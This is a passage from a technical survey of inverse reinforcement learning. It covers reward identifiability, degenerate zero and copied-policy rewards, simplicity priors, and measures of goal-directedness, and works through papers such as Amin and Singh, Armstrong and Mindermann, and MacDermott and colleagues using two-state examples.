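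2. In every other state s, let the agent choose between staying there forever and taking a gamble. The gamble leads to the worst state with probability α and to the best state otherwise, and the agent can't leave either. If the agent gambles, s is worth no more than the gamble. If it stays, s is worth no less.

The observer repeatedly halves the range of possible values of α to find the point at which the agent would be indifferent. If that point is α = 0.3, the reward in s is 0.7 on the rescaled range. The observer can do this for all states at once, so the number of experiments grows only as log(d/ε), where d is the number of states and ε is the largest error allowed. For 100 states and an error of 0.01, about 20 environments are enough.

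The algorithm always assigns a reward of 0 to one state and 1 to another, so its output never represents indifference. It turns an indifferent agent's arbitrary choices into a list of preferences. An observer could sometimes detect the indifference in the first phase by checking the agent's choice in both states of a pair. An agent that stays in both states, or switches in both, can't strictly prefer either one.

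An experimenter can rarely create arbitrary transition probabilities, so Amin and Singh also consider an observer who must choose from a fixed set of environments. At each step, their greedy algorithm picks the environment that guarantees the largest reduction in the volume of the set of rewards still consistent with the agent's behaviour, whatever the agent does. An experiment never removes more volume late in the sequence than it would have removed earlier. Amin and Singh use this to prove that n ln(V/ε) greedy experiments, where V is the initial volume, come within ε of the best reduction that any strategy could guarantee with n experiments. No experiment can rule out the constant rewards, but they form a line, which has no volume, so they don't affect the algorithm's choices.

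After the last experiment, the observer still has to choose one of the remaining rewards. Amin and Singh use Ng and Russell's linear program for this, taking the smallest gap in each state over all the environments. They therefore still rely on a margin to avoid the zero reward. They set the penalty weight λ to 0.5, because the program began to return the zero reward when λ was about 1.

They tested the method on 10 × 10 mazes in which the experimenter chose the walls. One random square had a reward of 10, five had 1, and the rest had 0. The error was the largest difference between the true and the recovered reward in any square, averaged over 20 simulations. After 25 mazes, the greedy algorithm had an error of 0.27, while the better of two methods that picked mazes at random had 0.97. The greedy algorithm had reached that level after 16 mazes.

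With only one maze, the error was above 5, even for the best of 100 random mazes with the best of several values of λ. A constant reward of 5 in every square would have had an error of 5, so on this measure the result from a single maze was worse than an uninformative answer. Repeated experiments reduced the error greatly, but 94 of the 100 squares had a true reward of zero, which suits a program that penalises non-zero rewards.

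### Adding a known payment

The zero reward is irrefutable only because the observer has nothing to compare the agent's preferences with. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) studies a person who brings the same private reward to a series of tasks. Each task adds a reward that the observer knows, and the person maximises the sum. For instance, a driver may have the task of parking the car and a private preference for not boxing in the neighbours. Two private rewards then lead to the same behaviour in all tasks only if they differ by a constant, so the scale of the private reward is no longer arbitrary.

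Suppose an agent privately values s1 at 1 more per step than s0, and the observer pays it x for each step in s0. The agent keeps going to s1 while x is below 1 and switches to s0 when x is above 1. An indifferent agent would go to s0 for any positive payment, so if the agent turns down 0.5 per step to be in s1, the observer can rule out the zero reward. This works only if the observer knows how much the agent values the payment. Otherwise, the units are arbitrary again.

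If the observer chooses the tasks, the number needed to identify the reward grows as log(1/ε) and does not depend on the number of states. Amin and colleagues cannot guarantee identification when someone else chooses the tasks, because the same task could repeat forever. The learner could then copy the first demonstration and never make another mistake, but it may never find out what the person wants. Their algorithm does limit how many tasks the learner performs noticeably worse than the person would have, to a number on the order of d² log(d/ε) for d unknown reward values.

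### Two discount factors

The observer can also compare agents that have the same reward but different degrees of patience. In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) assume that each agent receives, on top of its reward, a bonus of λ times the entropy of its choice, a measure of how unpredictable the choice is. (This λ is unrelated to the penalty weight.) The agent then takes every action with nonzero probability, and the log odds between two actions equal the difference in their action values divided by λ.

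The agent's action frequencies now show how much better one action is than another, as well as which is better. Under a constant reward, the agent would take all actions equally often, so any other behaviour rules that reward out. Requiring a unique optimal policy excludes no rewards, because every reward has exactly one.

A single environment is still not enough. Cao and colleagues prove that for any policy π that gives every action a positive probability, and any function v of the state, the reward

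R(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γE[v(s′)]

makes π optimal. If v is zero everywhere, the reward is λ log π(a|s), which is higher for the actions that the agent takes more often. This is the indicator reward again, in a form that suits agents that randomise.

Suppose λ is 1, γ is 0.5, and in each state the agent chooses the button that leads to s1 62% of the time. A reward of 1 for being in s1 would produce this behaviour, and so would a reward of ½ for pressing those buttons. If γ is 0.25, the first reward predicts 56%, because the agent gives less weight to its next state, while the second still predicts 62%. Observing a second agent with this discount factor would therefore show which of the two rewards is right. Without randomisation, both rewards would make both agents choose those buttons every time, so the second agent would add no information.

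Under the general theorem, if two agents' discount factors or transition probabilities differ enough, a reward that explains both agents either doesn't exist or is unique up to an added constant. The observer has to know λ, because doubling both λ and the reward leaves the behaviour unchanged. In a numerical test with 10 states and 5 actions, Cao and colleagues first used only an agent with γ = 0.95 and found a reward that reproduced its policy almost exactly but was far from the true one. After they added an agent with γ = 0.25, they recovered the true reward up to a constant, with errors about ten times smaller.

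Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give a test for whether the environments are different enough. An observer can compute it from the rank of a matrix of transition probabilities and discount factors. In the two-state example, exchanging the wiring passes the test, and so does changing the discount factor. All 100 of their random environments with 18 states and 5 actions also passed.

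The test always fails if part of the state changes independently of everything else, as the weather does. A reward of 1 on every sunny day gives an agent no reason to do anything, so observing behaviour can't reveal whether agents receive it, however many are observed. This reward is trivial but not constant, like the rewards built from Φ. Amin and Singh's all-powerful experimenter could expose it by building an environment in which the agent controls the weather, but real experimenters usually can't build such an environment.

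An observer who only wants to predict behaviour may not need to identify the reward. Rolland and colleagues used a grid in which a random wind pushed the agent. After observing four agents in different winds, they could derive the optimal policy for new winds without identifying the reward.

### Behaviour that no single reward explains

Abel and colleagues prove that two environments can each have a reward that expresses a given set of acceptable policies, even though no single reward expresses it in both. Their proof uses a version of the exchanged wiring with an extra start state that leads to s0 or s1 with equal probability. The designer accepts only policies that press "switch" in s0 and "stay" in s1. With state-only rewards, this requires r1 > r0 under the original wiring and r0 > r1 after the exchange.

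Abel and colleagues infer that a designer must know precisely which environment the agent will be in. In their example, only a designer who cares which buttons the agent presses needs to know this. A designer who wants the agent to be in s1 can use the reward (0, 1) under both wirings.

They suspect that similar cases exist when rewards may depend on the action. In their example, though, a reward of 1 for each accepted button press in s0 and s1 works under both wirings. More generally, if a state-action reward can make exactly the acceptable policies optimal in one environment where every policy visits every state, then Skalse and Abate's reward of 0 for allowed actions and −1 for all others does the same in every such environment. They may still be right about other tasks, such as ranking all the policies.

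In goal attribution, the agent may change its policy when the wiring changes, so the observer doesn't start from a fixed list of buttons. With four policies for each wiring, there are 16 pairs of policies. The table shows in how many of these pairs both policies can be strictly optimal under the same reward.

| What the reward may depend on | Original wiring only (of 4 policies) | Both wirings (of 16 pairs) |
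|---|---|---|
| State | 2 | 2 |
| State and action | 4 | 14 |
| State, action and next state | 4 | 16 |
| State and wiring | 2 | 4 |
| State, action and wiring | 4 | 16 |

With state-action rewards, the two excluded pairs are an agent that stays in place under both wirings and one that moves at every step under both. Let b0 be the extra reward for pressing "stay" instead of "switch" in s0, and b1 the same for s1. Under the original wiring, the value of "stay" exceeds that of "switch" by b0 + ½(V(s0) − V(s1)) in s0 and by b1 + ½(V(s1) − V(s0)) in s1. These differences sum to b0 + b1. After the exchange, the V terms change sign but still cancel, so the sum is still b0 + b1. An agent that stays in place presses "stay" in both states under the original wiring, which requires b0 + b1 > 0, but it presses "switch" in both after the exchange, which requires b0 + b1 < 0.

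An agent that stays in place however the buttons are wired looks at least as purposeful as one that always presses the same buttons, yet only the first is excluded. If the reward can depend on the next state, a reward of 1 for staying in the same state explains the first agent's behaviour. But allowing this dependence removes all the other exclusions too. After the exchange, every button leads to a different state than before, so the reward for pressing it can also differ. The observer can then write a separate indicator reward for each wiring, as if the reward depended on the wiring directly.

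A second environment therefore makes strictness somewhat more restrictive. With state-action rewards, it excluded no policy under one wiring, and it now excludes two pairs. But these exclusions come mostly from holding the reward fixed across environments. For rewards that depend on the state, or on the state and action, only a constant reward makes any of the excluded pairs optimal under both wirings. Strictness is needed only to rule out indifference, so forbidding constant rewards would exclude the same pairs.

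Whether the reward should stay fixed depends on what the observer counts as part of the state. A person who goes outside when it is sunny and stays inside when it rains isn't inconsistent, and most observers would include the weather in the state. An agent that goes to s1 under one wiring and to s0 under the other could likewise care about the wiring, and its behaviour under these two wirings doesn't show whether it does. Adding environments also doesn't exclude a machine that always presses the same button in a given state, because with state-action rewards its behaviour remains strictly optimal for its indicator reward however the observer changes the wiring.

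## Penalising complicated rewards instead of large ones

A penalty on the size of a reward, such as Ng and Russell's L1 penalty, can't distinguish a reward that reflects a real goal from one that copies the policy. Dividing either reward by 1,000 doesn't change the behaviour it explains, so both can be as small as the observer likes. Requiring a lead of 1 in each state fixes the scale, but the penalty can then favour the copy. In the two-state example, a reward for being in s1 has to be 2 to give "go to s1" that lead, while the indicator reward, which copies the policy, only has to be 1 for each correct button.

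Dividing a reward by 1,000 makes it much smaller but adds only a few characters to its description. The description of an indicator reward, however, has to include the policy itself, which is the point behind Fernandez's reply to Shah. Penalising description length therefore favours rewards that are simpler than the behaviour they explain.

### Agents and devices

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) uses description length to judge whether a system has a goal at all. It defines a device as a rule that turns inputs into outputs, and an agent as a utility function together with the assumption that the system acts to maximise it. Newton's laws explain why a falling stone's path is a parabola, but describing the stone as an agent that wants to reach the ground does not. The Go program AlphaGo includes a network that plays well without looking ahead. Describing this network directly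 takes a huge list of numbers, while "it wants to win at Go" is very short.

The comparison uses Bayes' rule:

1. Give each device program a prior weight of 2^−ℓ, where ℓ is its length in bits, so that every extra bit halves the weight. Weight the utility functions in the same way.
2. For each utility function, find the optimal actions. Assume that the system takes one of them with probability 1 − ε, choosing evenly between ties, and otherwise takes some other action. Average over all error rates ε from 0 to 1.
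3. Multiply each candidate's weight by the probability it gave to the observed actions, and add up the results separately for devices and agents.
4. Starting from even odds, the agents' share of the total is the probability that the system is an agent.

The zero reward has about the shortest description possible, so it starts with a high weight. But it makes every action optimal, so under it the model predicts random choice. Suppose an agent in the two-state example follows "go to s1". The reward (0, 1) predicts every move, while the zero reward gives each move a probability of ½, so its probability relative to (0, 1) halves with each step. If (0, 1) takes 20 more bits to describe, the two rewards are equally probable after 20 steps, and after 30 steps (0, 1) is about a thousand times as probable. No margin is needed to exclude the zero reward here, because the model of behaviour already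 penalises rewards that make several actions equally good.

The indicator reward is harder to exclude. Any program for a deterministic device can be turned into a slightly longer program for a utility function that equals 1 whenever the output matches the device's. Orseau and colleagues note that a device program can also contain a planner, so describing an agent as a device adds at most the length of the planner's code. Either description can therefore replace the other with a roughly fixed number of extra bits, plus a slowly growing term for the unknown error rate. As a result, the odds between agent and device stay within limits that barely widen, however long the observer watches a deterministic system.

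Orseau and colleagues suggest a prior that also penalises a device for its computing time. Planning is slow, so devices can no longer imitate agents without a large penalty. But if agents are not penalised for planning time, everything may look like an agent, so Orseau and colleagues propose counting the length of each utility function twice to compensate. This would count against the indicator reward, which is about as long as the policy it copies. However, the observer chooses the factor of two, and a different factor would move the boundary between agents and devices.

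### Testing the comparison on a grid

Orseau and colleagues moved a triangle around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons and compared the two descriptions of its path. The agent description had four possible goals, one per balloon, with a reward of 1 for reaching the goal balloon. In the device description, the next move depended on the last move and on what was in the cell ahead. The scores below are negative natural logarithms of the probability of the observed moves under each description, so lower is better.

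| Path | Device score | Agent score | Better description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent |
| Roundabout route to the blue balloon | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent |
| Turning at each wall | 20.1 | 45.6 | Device |
| Towards one balloon, then to another | 64.5 | 30.3 | Agent |
| 100 random moves | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device |

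The roundabout route took 66 steps when 36 would have been enough, so a path can be quite inefficient and still count as an agent's. The path with a change of target counts as an agent's only if goals may change along the way. With a fixed goal, the agent score is 92.1 and the device description scores better. Each change of goal at step t adds at least ln(t + 1) to the score, which discourages the observer from inventing changes. Explaining "always switch" as a desire for s1, then s0, then s1 again would score worse than guessing each move at random.

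These results support the comparison of agents with devices, but they don't test the simplicity prior, because all four goals had equal weight and none was an indicator reward. The agent score also depends on which goals are listed. Orseau and colleagues find it tempting to describe the wall-following triangle as wanting to avoid walls, but the score covers only the balloons as possible goals.

The zero reward wasn't on the list either, and including it could have changed the result for random moves. Giving each of the four moves a probability of ¼ scores 138.6 over 100 steps, better than either description in the table. If the zero reward implied these probabilities and had a fifth of the agents' weight, the probability that the random mover is an agent would rise from 8% to about 80%. Under the published formula, which also averages over an error rate that has no meaning when all actions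 are optimal, it would rise only to about 10%. An observer who doesn't want to call such a system an agent still has to exclude the zero reward separately.

### When the observer doesn't know how the agent plans

The zero reward predicts badly only because the observer has assumed that the agent is nearly optimal. People often aren't, and their mistakes follow patterns. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) therefore splits behaviour into two unknowns, a reward and a planner. The reward represents what the agent wants, and the planner is a function that turns any reward into a policy, including the effects of the agent's biases. A planner p and a reward R are compatible with a policy π if p(R) = π.

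Every reward is compatible with every policy, because a planner may ignore the reward and always produce π. Five of the pairs compatible with "go to s1" are:

| Planner | Reward | The agent, on this description |
|---|---|---|
| Maximises long-run reward | 1 in s1, 0 in s0 | Wants to be in s1 and acts sensibly |
| Minimises long-run reward | −1 in s1, 0 in s0 | Dislikes s1 and always makes the worst choice |
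| Takes the highest immediate reward | Indicator reward | Likes pressing these buttons |
| Takes the lowest immediate reward | Indicator reward with its sign reversed | Dislikes pressing these buttons but does so anyway |
| Follows "go to s1" regardless | Zero | Wants nothing |

In the last row, the zero reward fits the behaviour perfectly because the planner contains the whole policy. Changing the environment, as Amin and Singh propose, doesn't help in general, because the first two rows predict the same behaviour under any wiring of the buttons. A planner that ignores the reward can also include the agent's response to each wiring.

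Simplicity looks like the natural way to choose between the pairs. Armstrong and Mindermann measure it by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces an object, and prove that the last three rows are always close to the simplest pair. The proof converts one pair into another:

1. Take the simplest compatible pair, (p, R). A short piece of code applies p to R and produces the policy π.
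2. Another short piece of code turns π into a planner that always outputs π. Adding the zero reward completes the degenerate pair in the last row.
3. Alternatively, short code turns π into its indicator reward. Adding the planner that takes the highest immediate reward gives another degenerate pair, and reversing both signs gives the third.
4. If none of these conversions takes more than c bits, each degenerate pair is at most c bits longer than the simplest pair.

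A programming language is reasonable in this sense if c is small in it. The same argument applies to the second row of the table. Reversing the signs of both planner and reward takes little code, and doing it again restores the original pair, so the original and reversed pairs have nearly the same complexity. An agent's sensible reward and its opposite are therefore almost equally simple.

### Is the sensible pair the simplest one?

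Even a small difference in length matters here. Suppose the simplest pair takes 10,000 bits and c is 50. The degenerate pairs then take at most 10,050 bits, but under a prior that halves the weight for each additional bit, a pair that is 50 bits shorter gets about 10^15 times the weight. The theorem shows that the degenerate pairs are close to the simplest, but not which pair is simplest. Occam's razor chooses wrongly only if the sensible pair is longer than one of the degenerate pairs, and Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture that it is.

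They argue that a pair matching human judgement has to specify every bias precisely, such as why irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Those judgements also vary between cultures and individuals, and even with the order of the questions, so they seem to contain information that the policy lacks. Finally, philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple way to read preferences from behaviour without finding one.

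The result depends on whether the sensible pair is longer than the shortest program for the policy. The complexity of human biases isn't enough to decide this, because human behaviour is complex too. For the earlier agent in a huge maze, the shortest program may well be a planner plus the corner the agent heads for. The degenerate pairs would then have to contain this program plus some conversion code, so the sensible pair would be shorter by a few bits. The same could be true of people, if something like a planner and a reward produces their behaviour.

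Extra information does not always make a description longer. A formula for a sequence of numbers also determines how the sequence continues, yet it can be much shorter than the sequence. But Armstrong and Mindermann's argument from bias is stronger than this suggests, because a sensible pair determines how far each decision falls short of the best one, while for the degenerate pairs that shortfall is trivial. Unless some short calculation can derive these shortfalls from the policy, the sensible pair must be longer. Nobody has found such a calculation, which is some evidence for the conjecture but not a proof.

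The reversed pair is a practical problem even if the sensible pair is slightly simpler. An assistant that attributed the reversed reward to someone and tried to help would do the opposite of what they wanted. In physics, by contrast, adding two cancelling minus signs to a law would leave its predictions the same.

### Assumptions that behaviour can't supply

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs normative assumptions about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. Observation alone can't provide these. People often agree about what others want, so they must already share some of these assumptions.

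Looking inside the agent can help distinguish between rewards that explain the same behaviour. In their example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and calls with a very strong hand. She may want his money and judge from her cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and judge from his confidence that he has an even better hand. These rewards are opposites, but if her algorithm estimates her chances from the cards and calls when they are good, that suggests she wants the money. This inference depends on knowing that a variable in the algorithm really represents her chance of winning, which is much harder to establish in a brain than in a labelled program.

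Even a complete and correctly labelled algorithm may not be enough to determine an agent's goals. Armstrong's *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…* describes an agent that presses one button until an outsider presses a button marked X, then switches to a different one. Pressing X might override what the agent wants, free it from a constraint, or change what it enjoys, and the full algorithm is consistent with all three.

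Commenters on that post objected that a few obvious assumptions would be enough. One pointed out that if a person picks up a knife and makes a sandwich when they could have stabbed themselves, there is good reason to reject the reversed reward. Armstrong replied that rejecting particular rewards is easy, but many others remain, and ruling them all out would amount to writing the right reward by hand. The knife example assumes that people don't systematically act against their own wishes. That assumption is very safe but still normative, so the dispute is over how many normative assumptions are needed.

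Another commenter suggested requiring a simple reward and a planner that is effective at achieving it. This requirement excludes the planner that ignores the reward, but the commenter conceded that it tends to select things that are useful for many goals instead of the goal itself. Learning the planner from data is also difficult. Skalse and Abate report that Shah and colleagues met significant practical challenges in 2019 when they tried to learn the planner and the reward in separate steps.

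Changing the measure of simplicity doesn't obviously help. Armstrong and Mindermann consider adding running time to program length, but a planner that ignores its reward runs about as fast as the policy. Penalising only the reward favours the zero reward, and penalising only the planner favours the indicator reward. Requiring the planner and reward to have similar complexity excludes both, but the observer could then use the zero reward in some states and the indicator reward in others. Rohin Shah, introducing Armstrong's post, considers the proof suggestive but notes that it is specific to Kolmogorov complexity and doesn't clearly extend to the penalties used in machine learning.

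### The choice of language and the amount of data

The length of a program depends on the programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that one could design a language that encodes the sensible pair as the single character "0" and makes every other pair extremely long. Changing languages changes the length of the shortest program by at most a constant, roughly the length of a translator between the languages, but that constant can be arbitrarily large.

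More data reduces this effect only when the candidates make different predictions. In the two-state example, if a language adds another 50 bits to the description of (0, 1), that reward needs 50 more steps of data to overtake the zero reward. Orseau and colleagues give the general version for devices. If the true device has a description of ℓ bits, the mixture of all devices loses at most ℓ bits of predictive accuracy relative to it, however long the observations continue.

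Two pairs that produce the same policy give the same probability to every observation, so no observation changes the ratio of the pairs' probabilities. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer knows the whole policy, and even then the choice between compatible pairs depends on the language.

### Rewards that seldom change or use few features

An observer can use a simplicity prior to recover a reward if they fix the planner and know what kind of simplicity to expect. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, study agents whose rewards may change over a fixed number of steps. They use Cao and colleagues' model of an agent that randomises but takes better actions more often. That model fixes the scale of the reward and rules out the zero reward unless the agent chooses completely at random, but it still allows the copied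 reward, log π(a|s).

One of the priors Shehab and colleagues use selects the reward that changes least often. The algorithm works backwards from the last step and finds the longest period that a single unchanging reward can explain. It then repeats the search from there until it reaches the first step. Finding the sparsest solution is usually very hard, but they prove that this method finds the smallest possible number of changes in polynomial time.

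The two-state example shows how this prior can reject a copied policy. Suppose the agent gets 1 for each step in s1 and chooses the button that leads there 62% of the time, except at the last step, when its next position no longer matters and it chooses evenly. The copied reward has to change before the last step to fit this behaviour, while the true reward never changes. With at least two steps, every unchanging reward that fits is the true one plus a constant. All the evidence that the agent cares about s1 comes from its choice at the last step, when moving to s1 earns no reward. If it still favoured that button 62% of the time at that step, the copied reward would never change either, and the prior would select it.

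Shehab and colleagues tested the method on a 5 × 5 grid over 50 steps, with ten random rewards that each changed five times. Given the exact policy, or 8 million recorded trajectories, it found all five changes at the right times. It found an average of 3.5 changes with 1 million trajectories and 1.1 with 200,000. It never found more than five, because with less data a history with fewer changes still fits what the observer has seen. The test did not measure whether the reward values were correct.

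Their other prior selects rewards built from the fewest features, where the features stay fixed and only their weights change over time. If each column of a matrix lists the rewards at one step, the number of features needed is the rank of the matrix. Minimising rank is hard, so they minimise the nuclear norm, the sum of the matrix's singular values, though this isn't guaranteed to find the lowest rank. The nuclear norm penalises size as a proxy for complexity. Penalising size is less arbitrary here than in Ng and Russell's program because the model of behaviour fixes the scale of the rewards.

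In the experiment, the true reward combined two features, one for being at home and one for being at water. The method recovered both more cleanly than an earlier method for rewards that change. But many sets of features describe the same low-rank matrix, and Shehab and colleagues used the true features to choose which set to display. The pictures therefore show that the solution contained the right features, but an observer who didn't already know them would not have known which to pick.

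A transfer test avoids this problem. It used the rewards learned on the open grid to compute the best policies for two altered grids, then measured how well those policies predicted an agent with the true reward. Scores closer to zero are better.

| Source of the policy | Grid with barriers | Grid with sticky squares |
|---|---|---|
| True reward | −1.250 | −1.222 |
| Low-rank reward | −1.252 | −1.244 |
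| Earlier method for changing rewards | −1.355 | −1.278 |
| Single unchanging reward | −1.324 | −1.328 |
| Policy copied from the open grid | −1.285 | −1.302 |

The low-rank reward beat the copied policy on both grids, so it captured something about the agent that the policy alone didn't. The earlier method beat the copy only on the sticky grid, and the unchanging reward did worse than the copy on both. The test favoured the low-rank prior because the true reward consisted of two features, and Shehab and colleagues do not prove that the prior recovers the true reward in general.

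## A measure of goal-directedness that gives the constant reward a score of zero

In Cao and colleagues' model of agents that randomise, an agent with a constant reward chooses at random, so any regularity in behaviour is evidence against a constant reward. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) uses the same idea to score how strongly a system pursues a goal, and a constant reward always scores zero.

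### Better actions are only more probable

Cao and colleagues use a maximum-entropy IRL model. In state s, the agent takes action a with probability proportional to exp(βQ(s,a)), where Q(s,a) is the action value, including future bonuses for randomising. The parameter β (1/λ in their notation) measures competence. At β = 0 the agent chooses at random, and as β grows it comes closer to always taking the best action. If β is 1 and one of two actions has a value 1 higher than the other, the agent takes the better action 73% of the time.

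Under this model, every action has some probability, so no record of behaviour is impossible. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, consider this important for modelling people, whose worse choices the model treats as random mistakes. The review *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that margin methods tolerate mistakes less because they treat the demonstration as clearly better than the alternatives.

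Economists derived the same choice probabilities from dynamic discrete choice models, in which the agent always takes the best action but each action's payoff includes a random shock that the observer can't see. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) proves that the two models predict exactly the same behaviour if the shocks follow a suitable Gumbel distribution. Behaviour alone therefore can't show whether an unusual choice was a mistake or a passing preference.

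The original form of maximum-entropy IRL resembles Abbeel and Ng's apprenticeship learning. The observer computes the agent's feature totals and looks for the most random policy with the same totals. The reward weights are the multipliers that enforce this match. Zero weights are a solution only if random choice already produces the agent's totals, whereas in Abbeel and Ng's method the zero reward was as good a solution as any once the totals matched.

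A constant reward can still be the best fit. Suppose an agent in the two-state example switches 62% of the time, whichever state it is in. A state-only reward that favours s1 would make the agent prefer s1 from both states, and one that favours s0 would make it prefer s0 from both. Over a long record, neither predicts the agent as well as a constant reward. But the constant reward predicts each choice no better than a coin toss, so the observer can see that it doesn't explain the agent's behaviour.

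### Ambiguities that remain

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, work out which rewards produce the same noisy policy when the environment and β are known. They find two kinds of change to the reward that leave that policy unchanged. The first adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each move, as in the disguised zero rewards. The second, possible when the reward may depend on the next state, raises the reward for arriving in one state and lowers it for arriving in another while keeping the action's average reward the same.

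Rewards for moves that never happen are unconstrained, so a reward that depends on the next state could differ between the two wirings of the buttons. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that the learned reward can take any value for actions whose effects have changed.

Economists often settle the choice of Φ by fixing the reward of one action in each state. In a study of bus maintenance, that action is replacing the engine, whose cost is part of the model. Kang calls this a normalisation, not a restriction. It excludes no behaviour in the environment that supplied the data, but it can change predictions for other environments. Suppose an agent's true reward is 1 in s1 and 0 in s0, and the observer fixes the reward for "stay" at zero in both states. The reward that fits is then 1 for "switch" in s0 and −1 for "switch" in s1. If the wiring is exchanged so that the two actions swap effects,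 an optimal agent with the true reward would settle in s1. An optimal agent with the fitted reward would settle in s0, collecting 1 each time it pressed "switch".

### Scoring predictions against chance

MacDermott and colleagues start from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that an observer may attribute goals to a system when doing so helps to predict it. Their measure is called maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. It scores a policy against a utility function, which in an MDP is the sum of the rewards over a fixed number of decisions. The calculation has four steps:

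1. Find every level of expected utility that some policy could attain.
2. For each level, find the most random policy that attains it. These are the model policies, and together they cover all levels of competence.
3. Pick the model policy that best predicts the agent's actual choices, measured by average log probability.
4. Subtract the log probability that random choice would give.

In symbols, with k actions available at each decision, the score is

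MEG = max over m of E[Σₜ (log m(aₜ|sₜ) − log(1/k))],

where m ranges over the model policies and E averages over what the agent does. In an MDP, the model policies are the noisy policies of maximum-entropy IRL, with β running from minus infinity to infinity.

Under a constant utility, all policies have the same expected utility, so there is only one level to consider in step 1. The most random policy at that level is random choice, so step 4 subtracts the value found in step 3 from itself, and the score is zero. This holds for any utility that values all policies equally, so the observer doesn't need a list of forbidden rewards.

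Rescaling a utility does not change the goal-directedness score. A policy that attains 5 under one utility attains 10 when every payoff doubles, so the list of model policies stays the same. Without the search over competence levels, the score would depend on the utility's units. MacDermott and colleagues consider a mouse that always finds its cheese, with a utility of 1 for cheese and −1 for none. With β fixed at 1, the log probability of its choice is −0.13, and doubling the utility raises this to −0.018.

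Reversing the sign of a utility also leaves the list unchanged, so an agent that always does as badly as possible scores as high as one that always does as well as possible. MacDermott and colleagues accept this because neither performance is likely to be an accident. They mention the option of giving a negative score to agents that do worse than chance. The unsigned score doesn't distinguish a sensible reward from its opposite, which was the practical worry about Armstrong and Mindermann's reversed pair.

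If a policy is the only optimal one, no other policy attains the maximum utility, so it is one of the model policies. It assigns probability 1 to each of its own actions, and since the logarithm of 1 is zero, the score reaches its maximum of log k per decision. The margin over other policies doesn't matter, since a reward of one billionth in s1 gives the same model policies as a reward of 1. Ties lower the score gradually. If an agent makes one choice among four actions and two of them tie for best, its highest possible score is log 4 − log 2, or half the maximum.

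MacDermott and colleagues also show that the predictive score is concave in β, and that its slope at any β is the agent's expected utility minus the model policy's. If the agent has the same expected utility as random choice, the slope is zero at β = 0, so random choice is the best model and the score is zero.

### A mouse and two states

In MacDermott and colleagues' main example, a mouse stands in the middle of a corridor with cheese at the left or right end, each equally likely. The mouse can see the cheese and makes one move. Suppose it heads for the cheese 80% of the time. The best model policy also does so 80% of the time, which requires β = log 2. The average log probability this policy assigns to the mouse's moves is 0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2 = −0.50. Random choice gives log ½ = −0.69, so the mouse scores the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always heads for the cheese scores 0 + 0.69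 = 0.69.

In the two-state example, suppose the agent starts in s0 and makes an even number of decisions, and let the utility be the number of decisions after which it is in s1. The agent can always reach either state in one move, so each model policy has a fixed probability p of pressing the button that leads to s1. "Go to s1" presses that button every time, so p = 1 predicts it perfectly and it scores log 2, or 0.69, per decision. "Always switch" is in s1 after half of its decisions, as often as random choice would be on average, so it scores 0. A utility that favours s0 has the same model policies, and a constant utility always gives a score of 0, so no fixed utility over the two states gives "always switch" a positive score.

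The answer changes when the number of decisions is odd, because the agent then spends one more step in s1 than in s0. With three decisions, "always switch" scores 0.17 in total, out of a possible 2.08. With one decision, it gets the maximum score because it is the same as going to s1.

The score also depends on the starting state. If the agent starts in s0, "always stay" never leaves s0 and scores 0.69 per decision, but it scores 0 if the agent is equally likely to start in either state. MacDermott and colleagues similarly warn that two almost identical policies can get very different scores if one early choice sends them to different parts of the environment.

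### The choice of target variables

When the observer doesn't know the utility, MacDermott and colleagues choose some target variables and take the highest score over all utilities that depend only on those variables. If the target is whether the mouse gets the cheese, only three utilities differ in substance: wanting cheese, wanting to avoid it and being indifferent.

The choice of target can decide the result. The table shows the mouse's highest score for three targets.

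| Behaviour | Getting the cheese | Direction of the move | Cheese's location and direction of the move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always towards the cheese | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Always away from the cheese | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Always left | 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Random | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the last column, all the deterministic policies score the maximum. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that every deterministic policy does so when the target is its own actions and the class of utilities is expressive enough. The middle column shows that the target must also include whatever the agent responds to. When the target includes both, the utility can be the indicator reward, which makes any deterministic policy uniquely optimal. MacDermott and colleagues conclude that scoring a language model against the text it outputs would not be very insightful.

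Their remedy is to leave actions out of the target and use, for example, states instead. This helps only if the states don't reveal the actions. In the two-state example, moves never fail, so the sequence of states reveals every button the agent pressed. If utility may be any function of the whole sequence, the observer can assign 1 to the sequence that "always switch" produces and 0 to all others, which gives "always switch" a score of log 2 per decision. Orseau and colleagues used a different remedy, penalising complicated utilities.

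The utility can also be a sum of payoffs for single states, provided the payoffs change with time. An agent that wants to be in s1 after its first decision, in s0 after its second and so on will always switch if it starts in s0. MacDermott and colleagues' formal definition of an MDP allows such payoffs. The score of 0 for "always switch" therefore depends on using a utility that stays fixed over time and does not depend on actions. If the starting state is random, payoffs that change with time are not enough, but a utility over the whole sequence, including the start, still is.

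The score drops when some actions have the same effect on the state. Suppose s1 again has the extra "wait" button, which does the same as "stay", and the agent always presses "stay" there. A utility over states predicts "stay" with a probability of at most ½, compared with ⅓ for random choice. The score for a decision in s1 is then log 1.5, or 0.41, out of a possible 1.10.

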